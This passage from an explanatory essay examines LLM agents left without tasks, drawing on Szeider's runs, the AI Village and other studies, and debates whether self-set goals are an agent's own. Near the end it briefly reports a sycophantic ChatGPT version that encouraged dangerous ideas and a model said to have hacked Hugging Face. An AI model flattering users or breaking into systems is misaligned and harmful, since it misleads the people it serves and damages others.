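He ran six models from 2025 three times each, for ten cycles per run, and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns.

| Model | Multi-cycle projects | Inquiry into its own processes | Theories about its own nature |
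|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 7 |

The agent that designed the ant-trail algorithm ran on o3. It worked out when the algorithm would converge in an example with two routes, planned a test in a grid world and wrote a simulation that it couldn't run. In the last cycle, it traced through the code, found four bugs and planned to fix them.

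A Gemini agent investigated whether it could predict its own behavior. It predicted that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by reading its notes. An Opus agent started with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same one after every plank has been replaced, and applied it to its own identity. After the operator questioned a link the agent had drawn to Gödel's theorems, the agent turned to scientific theories of consciousness. None of the 18 agents asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session.

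Szeider ran each model only three times, with settings that add little randomness, which tends to make repeated runs more alike. Grok showed all three patterns despite having one of the least random settings, so the settings can't be the only reason that other models were consistent.

### What the agents say about themselves

Szeider also asked the models to rate the agents' subjective experience from 1 (none) to 10 (fully human). He switched models after the tenth cycle, so each model rated other models' histories as if they were its own. GPT-5 gave an average of 1.6 and Sonnet 6.9. Grok gave its own histories 1.0 and Sonnet's 9.3. The correlation between raters was only 0.23, and the pattern of behaviour did not predict the rating. The scores seem to depend at least as much on which model gave them as on the history it rated.

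*What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2026) adds an experiment on such self-reports. Agents had to submit data that the software always rejected, each time for a new reason, and rate how unpleasant this was from 1 to 7 with every action. They had a tool that supposedly cleared their "internal buffers" in half of the 80 runs and a tool for checking the system's status in the other half. Neither tool affected the task. Ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after the fake reset and hardly changed after the status check.

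The reports may have reflected nothing inside the model, or the wording may have changed something that they did reflect. Szeider argues that behaviour alone can't show which is true. Either way, an agent's remark that it is enjoying a project or getting better at it is poor evidence that it is.

### Free weeks in the AI Village

The AI Village, run by the research group AI Digest, gives a group of agents their own computers, internet access and a shared chat. The organisers usually assign a goal, but Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that agents get to choose their own every few weeks.

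AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) describes one week, beginning on 6 October 2025, in which the agents chose their own goals. An organiser ruled out documents, spreadsheets and reports of supposed bugs, because the agents had been producing so many of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made six pieces of computer-generated art and GPT-5 archived AI research papers. Claude Opus 4.1 still wrote an AI governance framework and a history of the Village, which is close to what the organiser had ruled out. o3 tried to build a bot to fetch NASA's astronomy picture of the day, but formatting errors kept stopping it. According to AI Digest's timeline, o3 was still debugging the bot a week later, after the free week had ended and it had been assigned the goal of building a website.

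In December, the organiser asked the agents to pick something entirely new. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) describes DeepSeek-V3.2 building a dashboard of the Village's activity and Claude Opus 4.5 corresponding with people about AI consciousness. Two Gemini agents catalogued computer faults until the organiser explained that most were probably the agents' own mistakes.

In February 2026, another organiser urged the agents not to "sleep, wait, or monitor". AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) lists a shared timeline of the Village's history, which grew to 487 events, and a series of 52 essays by Claude Sonnet 4.6 about how agents work together. In the last essay, Sonnet tried to draw the series together but admitted that it hadn't read most of the essays.

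Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote these summaries, and AI Digest warns that they may contain errors. The agents also influenced one another, and the organisers stepped in when they disapproved. On the AI Village blog, the organisers call such events "existence proofs". The events are evidence that agents can pursue a self-chosen goal for days, but they don't show how often or why agents do this.

### Agents that mostly read

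Many agents without a task never start a project. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) placed agents based on ten mostly small or older models in folders modelled on public services, such as a city's budget process. Their prompts included "Do what you want." Of 1,800 such runs, 18.7% produced a file or a self-chosen task. In 80.3%, the agent wrote no files and kept going until it ran out of turns or time, often rereading the same files. In about a third of the runs, the agent said it needed an instruction, but the software gave it no way to ask for one.

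Both this study and Szeider's tested Claude Sonnet 4. In Szeider's loop, it investigated its own nature in all three runs. In the public-service folders, where it could end the run, it produced something 32.2% of the time, typically by reading each file once, writing a summary and stopping. In a nearly empty folder, it did so 10.7% of the time. The studies count different things, since an inquiry into an agent's own nature might not be counted as a file or task. Even so, a model's behaviour without a task clearly depends on the software around it.

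*OpenLife* (2026) reports a similar dependence for six agents that used the chat service Discord. At first, nearly all their messages were reactions to people or other agents. They began to initiate most of their messages themselves only after the researchers changed the setup.

### The loop, part by part

The table compares two kinds of task-free agent with two kinds of system that learn by changing their weights. CURIOUS, the arm with the cubes, represents classical autotelic learners, and Absolute Zero represents models trained on tasks they set themselves.

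| Question | CURIOUS | Absolute Zero | Eko | Szeider's agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it state a goal before acting? | Always | Always | Often, but the share was not measured | Clearly in some runs, but the share was not measured |
| Could it fail its own test? | Yes | Yes | Yes for heights and counts, hardly for pictures | Rarely |
| Does its choice follow learning progress? | Yes, by design | No, its reward follows difficulty | Not measured | Not measured |
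| Does practice change later ability? | Yes, through weights | Yes, through weights | Yes, through notes, on three of four tests | Not measured |
| Does a goal survive a context reset? | Does not apply | Does not apply | Sometimes, through files | Not measured |

A goal has to come before the action because an observer, or the agent, can describe almost any result as a goal afterwards. On the island that Cloos and colleagues built, Agent 1 set a goal when it announced a hopping circuit of the cubes before trying it. In another session, it noticed 25 blocks lying around after earlier throws, named them an "accidental stone forest" and walked among them. The forest was not a goal, because Agent 1 named it only after the throws had produced it.

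A test of success is weaker when the agent writes it. Agent 6 set itself a height of 30 units, which it could either reach or miss. Arranging twelve cubes as a sailboat has no comparable standard. The Gemini agent that tried to predict itself failed its test, then decided to predict only whether its next action would be internal or external. This is much easier, especially for an agent that also chooses the action. CURIOUS can't relax its standard in this way. Eko's juggler could have, but made its standard stricter instead.

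Szeider did not compare agents that had run for ten cycles with new ones, so nobody knows whether the agents learned anything from their projects. He could test this by giving a routing problem to two new copies of the o3 agent, one with the original's notes and one without.

His agents also never lost their history, so the fact that they could stay with a project for ten cycles is weak evidence that the project would survive a reset. Eko's goals sometimes survived one. For example, Agent 9 tried and failed to reach the Spire in its first hour, then reached it in the next. Whether a goal survives depends on what the agent writes down, as the repeated tasks in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* show.

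### Testing for learning progress in the logs

Learning progress is the most important gap in the table, because it connects practice to the next choice of goal in a system like CURIOUS. Researchers could look for it in Eko's records, which contain the state of the island at every moment as well as the agent's text.

They would first divide each record into attempts and score them by what happened on the island, not by what the agent wrote. The existing activity timelines are too coarse to separate attempts, since their shortest entries cover five minutes and a throw takes seconds. Scores for different activities also need a common scale, which could come from dividing each result by the best any agent achieved in that activity.

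For each choice at time $t$, they could then calculate three quantities for every activity $g$ the agent knows, using only earlier attempts. $\text{ALP}_t(g)$ is absolute learning progress. $N_t(g)$ is novelty, here the share of recent attempts that produced something the agent hadn't made before. $H_t(g)$ is habit, the share of recent sessions in which the agent did that activity. The model of choice would be

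$$p_t(g) = \frac{\exp\left(w_L\,\text{ALP}_t(g) + w_N\,N_t(g) + w_H\,H_t(g)\right)}{\sum_{g'} \exp\left(w_L\,\text{ALP}_t(g') + w_N\,N_t(g') + w_H\,H_t(g')\right)}$$

The weights $w_L$, $w_N$ and $w_H$ measure how strongly each quantity attracts the agent. Researchers would fit them on some sessions and use them to predict choices in others. If the predictions are just as good without the learning-progress term, the logs contain no evidence that learning progress guides the agent.

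In an invented example, an agent can throw blocks for height, build towers or make pictures on the ground. Its last six throws reached 19, 20, 20, 26, 26 and 32 units, and the best throw by any agent reached 40. The average rose from 19.7 in the first three of these throws to 28 in the last three, so progress on throwing is $8.3/40$, or about 0.21. Every recent tower had five blocks and every picture was complete, so progress on both is zero. Every picture had a new subject, so pictures score 1 for novelty and the other activities score 0.

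| What guides the agent | Throw | Tower | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress only ($w_L = 10$) | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Novelty only ($w_N = 3$) | 5% | 5% | 91% |

The clearest evidence would come after the throws stopped improving. An agent that chooses goals by how much it is improving at them should then lose interest in throwing, but one that acts from habit should continue.

Eko agents often returned to beat their own height records, which fits learning progress as long as the heights keep rising. Agent 9's behavior fits less well. In hour 13, it threw a block to a height of 36. In its final notes, it estimated that a throw from the top of the Spire would reach about 50 and marked this as untested. It knew how to climb the Spire, but it spent hours 15 to 30 mostly laying patterns on the ground. An agent drawn to improvement would probably have tried the throw, but one case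 can't rule out that progress had some influence.

Novelty or habit better explains Agent 12's hourly pictures. The agent kept using the same twelve cubes and the ring, and the pictures did not become noticeably harder. It may still have been getting better at placing cubes. The island reports every failed placement, so researchers could check whether failures became rarer. To tell novelty from habit, they could edit the agent's list to show that the agent had already made every picture it could think of. The agent should then look for another activity if it was seeking novelty, or make an old picture again if it was acting from habit.

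The logs have a basic weakness because practice itself causes improvement. An agent that keeps choosing to throw from habit will get better at throwing, and may then seem to have chosen it for the progress. The habit term only partly corrects for this. A stronger test would give two copies of one agent different notes, one set showing that throwing has recently improved and towers have levelled off, and the other showing the reverse. If, over many sessions, each copy favours the activity its notes show improving, recorded progress affects what the agent does. Cloos and colleagues have already shown that editing notes can change an agent's abilities, so the method is feasible.

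Szeider's runs are too short for any of this. Each person in the monster guessing game made 250 free choices, but an agent that spends ten cycles on one project makes only a handful.

### Where the first project comes from

Learning progress could not explain an agent's first project, even if the test found it, because an agent that hasn't practised anything has no progress to compare. In several of Szeider's runs, the agent's direction was already clear in the first cycle or two.

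Part of the explanation is that the software requires output. Szeider's loop always starts another cycle, and Eko receives a request not to stop. This may explain why agents keep acting, but not what they do. Most of Kozachek and Srivastava's agents also kept going until they reached a limit, and they spent the time reading.

Patterns learned from human text better explain the content of these projects. In *AI Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, the software engineer changkun repeatedly gave Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex a clean computer and no goal. Claude always built Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and Codex always built a to-do list. Both are familiar programming exercises. The Game of Life also appeared in one of Szeider's Opus runs and in the AI Village, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 used it to test a way of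 pasting code. The game is so popular that its recurrence could be a coincidence, but models that draw on familiar material would be expected to return to it.

changkun notes that he used only one version of each model, and that an empty computer invites programming. He also found that a small instruction changed how a project developed. Without guidance, Claude kept adding shallow features to its simulation. When he suggested spending 80% of its effort on consolidating and 20% on exploring, it moved on to more advanced mathematics within the same subject. This was a single comparison, but it suggests that a sentence in a prompt can do some of the work that a goal-selection rule does in a classical agent.

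Szeider, too, thinks training on human text is the most plausible source of his agents' behaviour. Cloos and colleagues argue that memorised examples can't fully explain Eko, since the agents learned things about an unfamiliar island that later improved their performance. These views are compatible, because Claude could have known about bowling from its training and still have had to find out how the rock rolls.

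Training also can't easily explain why 13 copies of the same agent, starting from identical islands, ended up with such different pastimes. Small early differences may have grown as the agents wrote them down. Agent 12's false belief about climbing left it with fewer things to do than the others, which may be partly why it started making pictures.

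## Whether self-set goals are the agent's own

Agent 12 laid out a sailboat on Eko's island without any person suggesting it. Whether this makes the sailboat the agent's own goal depends on what "own" means.

In the weakest sense, a goal is the agent's own if the agent produced it. A stricter sense requires the agent to have chosen the goal by a standard it can revise, as someone who has always picked jobs by salary can decide that free time matters more. The strictest sense requires the goal to serve something that matters to the agent itself, as the goal of getting lunch does for a hungry person.

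| Example | Did it produce the goal? | Can it revise the standard behind the choice? | Does the goal serve something that matters to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURIOUS, pushing a cube to a spot | Partly, since it picks the spot | No | Nothing suggests so |
| Eko, laying out a sailboat | Yes | Perhaps, through its notes | Nothing suggests so |
| A bacterium, swimming towards food | No, it inherited the goal | No | Arguably, since it starves without food |
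| A person, taking up climbing | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whether a bacterium counts as an agent depends on which of these senses is used. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, counts it as an agent with its own goals because it constantly makes its own parts to stay alive, without being told to. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, don't count single cells as agents because a cell's reaction to light seems to depend on its type rather than its experience.

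A system must do more than state a goal to produce one. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) distinguishes systems that describe themselves as having goals from systems whose goals shape what they do. For example, a language model can write that it will build a tower but then spend the session rereading its files.

### The designer's drive

CURIOUS chooses between goals such as pushing and lifting according to learning progress. Its programmers wrote that rule, and the agent can't reject it. One objection to the autotelic approach is that such an agent only acts on a drive its designer gave it, however many goals it sets itself.

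According to *Machine Intentions*, sceptics often wonder how an artifact could act of its own accord if its design completely determines its purpose. Jaeger accepts that software can choose among tasks without human intervention, but argues that it always does so on behalf of the people who supplied its instructions, data and objectives. He applies this to language models too, because people programmed them to complete phrases.

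Adding another drive doesn't answer the objection. In *DeepThought*, Oliveira, Figueiredo and colleagues (2023) complain that the goals of language-model agents come either from outside or from random exploration. Their proposed architecture has a built-in "desire" to understand and control the world, and rewards actions that improve its world model's predictions. But the designers wrote this reward, just as Schmidhuber wrote the similar one he designed in 1991.

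The objection assumes that whoever wrote the drive also owns the goals that result. The designers of SAGG-RIAC wanted an arm that learned to reach, but the formula they wrote for its drive made it spend its early training aiming at points it could not reach. The designers did not have those goals themselves, even though the drive they wrote produced them.

### Evolution as a designer

One reply is that people did not design their own drives either. Evolution supplied hunger and curiosity, but nobody attributes a person's goal of eating lunch to evolution. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil treat the two cases alike, arguing that every autonomous system needs a goal to set it in motion and that this goal comes from a designer, "whether this is a programmer or, metaphorically, mother nature".

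Evolution has no intentions, so a hungry person isn't acting on its behalf, whereas a program may well be acting on its programmer's. But a designer's intentions can't be enough to make a goal the designer's rather than the agent's. People bred border collies to herd sheep, yet a collie that rounds up children in a park is still doing something it wants to do.

The collie also differs from CURIOUS in that many of its drives help to keep it alive, and it would starve if it lost its hunger. If programmers deleted the learning-progress rule from CURIOUS, the arm would choose its goals at random but would otherwise be no worse off.

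People can also resist an evolved drive, for example by fasting, while CURIOUS can't reduce the influence of learning progress on its choices. Programmers could add a component that adjusts the drive, but they would have to write its rule, and the objection would apply to that rule. People face a similar regress, because someone who fasts relies on another motive, such as faith or vanity, which also came from somewhere.

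The comparison with evolution therefore refutes the claim that an agent's drive can never be its own if something else supplied it, but it doesn't show that anything matters to existing machines.

### Nicholas Shea's argument

Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, summarises a paper he published that November in the philosophy journal *Mind & Language*. He accepts that AI systems, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes, but argues that people impose the purposes current systems act for. In living things, he argues, purposes arise naturally, "in synergy with goal-directed behaviour", and current AI systems lack this process. He thinks their purposes are imposed even when a system pursues goals its makers didn't want.

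*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract, describes a family of theories that includes Shea's earlier work and suggests how the argument might go. According to these theories, a thing's function depends on which of its effects caused it to persist. If a pattern of brain activity helped ancestral frogs reproduce by carrying information about flies, carrying that information is its function in frogs today. Feedback during learning can also create functions.

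On this reading, catching flies keeps frogs alive, and frogs that stay alive pass on the habit of catching flies. Building a tower doesn't keep Eko running in the same way, because the software starts the next session whether the tower stands or falls.

Shea writes that machines could come to have purposes of their own, as living things do, and that there are "tiny hints" of this already. He adds that people could instead develop AI systems as increasingly powerful tools, leaving organisms as the only source of purpose.

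In Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026), the philosopher Tom Cochrane argues that genuine agents have goals because they care about things, and that living things can generate goals because their minds develop out of the processes that keep their bodies alive. He compares an AI system's sub-goals to a footballer's attempt to run past a defender, which is meaningless without the larger goal of scoring. The comparison fits an agent with an assigned task better than it fits Eko. Eko has no task, so building towers either serves the general instruction to explore or, on Cochrane's view, is mere activity.

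### A reply from training

The best reply to Shea is that training also preserves behaviour because of its effects, including behaviour that nobody wanted. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT that was rewarded for positive responses and became so sycophantic that it encouraged dangerous ideas. Nobody gave it the purpose of flattering people, so if it had that purpose, the purpose seems to have emerged from feedback, much as the frog's did.

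Shea could answer that people set the rewards and that flattery, unlike eating, does not keep a system going. But companies tend to keep models that users like and retire others, so a model's behaviour can affect whether it keeps running. The difference then starts to look like one of degree. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) similarly says that goals in general emerge by degrees, as systems use information about their environment to stay viable.

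The abstract on functions is about what AI systems represent, not who owns their goals, but its argument can be used to defend Shea's conclusion. It argues that the parts of an AI system get their functions from what people design, deploy or use the system for, even if nobody knows what the parts do. Roman concrete resists seawater because of mineral structures the Romans knew nothing about, yet the abstract holds that forming those structures was the minerals' function. By the same reasoning, a purpose can come from people who never thought about the details, and harmful flattery would be a malfunction rather than a new purpose.

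Shea's conclusion seems right for the agents without a task, at least so far, since their projects had no effect on whether they kept running. But that is because of how researchers set up the experiments, and someone could build an agent that has to earn the money for its own computing time. That agent would be further along the path Shea describes, though it might still not care whether it kept running.

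Svensson (2026), in *Why agency and natural purpose should be kept out of evolutionary biology*, argues against using either concept in that field. If organisms have no natural purposes, machines can't differ from them by lacking such purposes, though organisms would still need food to survive.

Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, compares two kinds of small neural network that evolved to control simulated creatures. The two were equally successful in the same environment. In one, signals only travelled forwards, while the other had a set of elements that influenced one another. By her analysis, only the second formed a causally autonomous entity. She concludes that whether goals mean anything to a system depends on what the system is, not on what it does. If so, even a complete record of Eko's actions could not show whether its goals mean anything to it.

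It is also unclear what would own a language-model agent's goal. *Position* (2025) argues that these agents lack a stable identity even when they have external memory. All 13 Eko agents had the same weights, so if the pictures were anyone's goal, that goal belonged to the weights combined with Agent 12's notes. In that case, copying the notes into a second folder would create a second owner.

In the April 2026 post *Representation and Agency*, Shea adds that a sophisticated agent needs ways to stop its goals from undermining one another. A person at a buffet, for instance, weighs the appeal of the food against what friends will think. An agent could set itself many goals and still lack this unity of purpose.

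### New goals that grow out of given ones

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil don't require an agent to be alive or conscious. In their model, an agent starts with goals that come from its designer or its nature, and develops new ones while pursuing them. For example, a capuchin monkey looking for food learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone, and may then try to crack open any object it finds.

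What such an agent does depends on its history, the actions available to it and its environment. Its actions then change all three, so two agents of the same kind can end up with different goals. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil call the resulting behaviour "authentic" because it depends on what the individual agent has experienced.

In 2024, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that language models did not yet meet this standard. Coscientist, a system that designed and ran chemistry experiments, had four fixed tools and kept no history from one experiment to the next. Characters in another system, a simulated town, did have histories. When one character was prompted to hold a Valentine's party and invited others, those who accepted changed their plans. But van Lier and Muñoz-Gil doubted that this design would work as well outside its closed world.

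They expected systems that fit the model to appear soon, and Eko arguably does, within its island. Its notes give it a history, it can write new programs to control its body, and discovering the jumping throw led Agent 1 to set itself new goals. Those goals were its own in the sense that they depended on what it had learned. Shea could accept this and still deny that the agent had a purpose of its own, because an agent can fit the model without anything mattering to it.

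### A fixed drive and changing goals

In the classical design, an agent's goals keep changing while its drive stays the same, so anyone who knows the drive, the goal space and the agent's competence can forecast its behaviour fairly easily. The invented robot arm, for example, chose pushing 52% of the time because it was improving at it. If that improvement stops and the other figures stay the same, the formula predicts that the arm will choose pushing 5% of the time and lifting, at which it is getting worse, 81% of the time, up from 36%. Longer forecasts are less certain because they depend on how fast the arm learns, but its goals will always be among the four it can represent.

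Nobody has written down the drive of a language-model agent. Removing Eko's personality file made no clear difference, so much of what guides its choices is probably spread across its weights and may not be a single drive. No programmer decided that Agent 12 should prefer pictures it hadn't made before, which weakens the objection about engineered drives but doesn't show that the drive is the agent's own.

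What guides such an agent can also change while it runs, as Agent 12's note about climbing shows. An agent that could rewrite its own standards would have a better claim to choosing its own goals and also be harder to predict.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil expect that people will be able to predict the range of things a type of agent will do, but not exactly what an individual agent will do. The Eko agents fit this description, since it would have been hard to predict which of them would spend its time making pictures.

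Researchers can estimate the range by running many copies, but they may miss rare projects. If each copy has a one-in-ten chance of taking up a harmful project, there is a 25% chance that none of 13 copies will. The results may also not apply to a different prompt or environment. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervening in a system to test whether it stores and stabilises a goal or only appears to have one. Editing Eko's notes is a simple intervention of this kind, but it can't remove preferences in the weights.

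### Harm does not depend on ownership

A robot that decides to heat an empty pan can start a fire whether the decision came from its own purpose, a drive its designer built in or a pattern in its training text. A filter can therefore check proposed goals for danger without identifying where they came from.

Whether a goal is the agent's own still affects how people explain an incident. In July 2026, news organisations reported that an OpenAI model had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’* (Salvaggio, 2026) criticises the AI industry for reading intentions into such behaviour. It cites as an example Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who thinks the models were trying to understand how they would be graded. The damage is the same whether or not the model had intentions, but the right explanation could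 help prevent another break-in.

The law can also assign responsibility without settling whether an agent's goals are its own. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, separate the legal status of AI systems from responsibility for what they do, and would use existing law to attribute their conduct to people and companies. *How to Count AIs* argues that holding those people accountable can't be enough, because AI agents already pursue "goals of their own" that people can't fully control. This argument needs only the least demanding sense of "own", in which the system produced a goal that nobody asked for.
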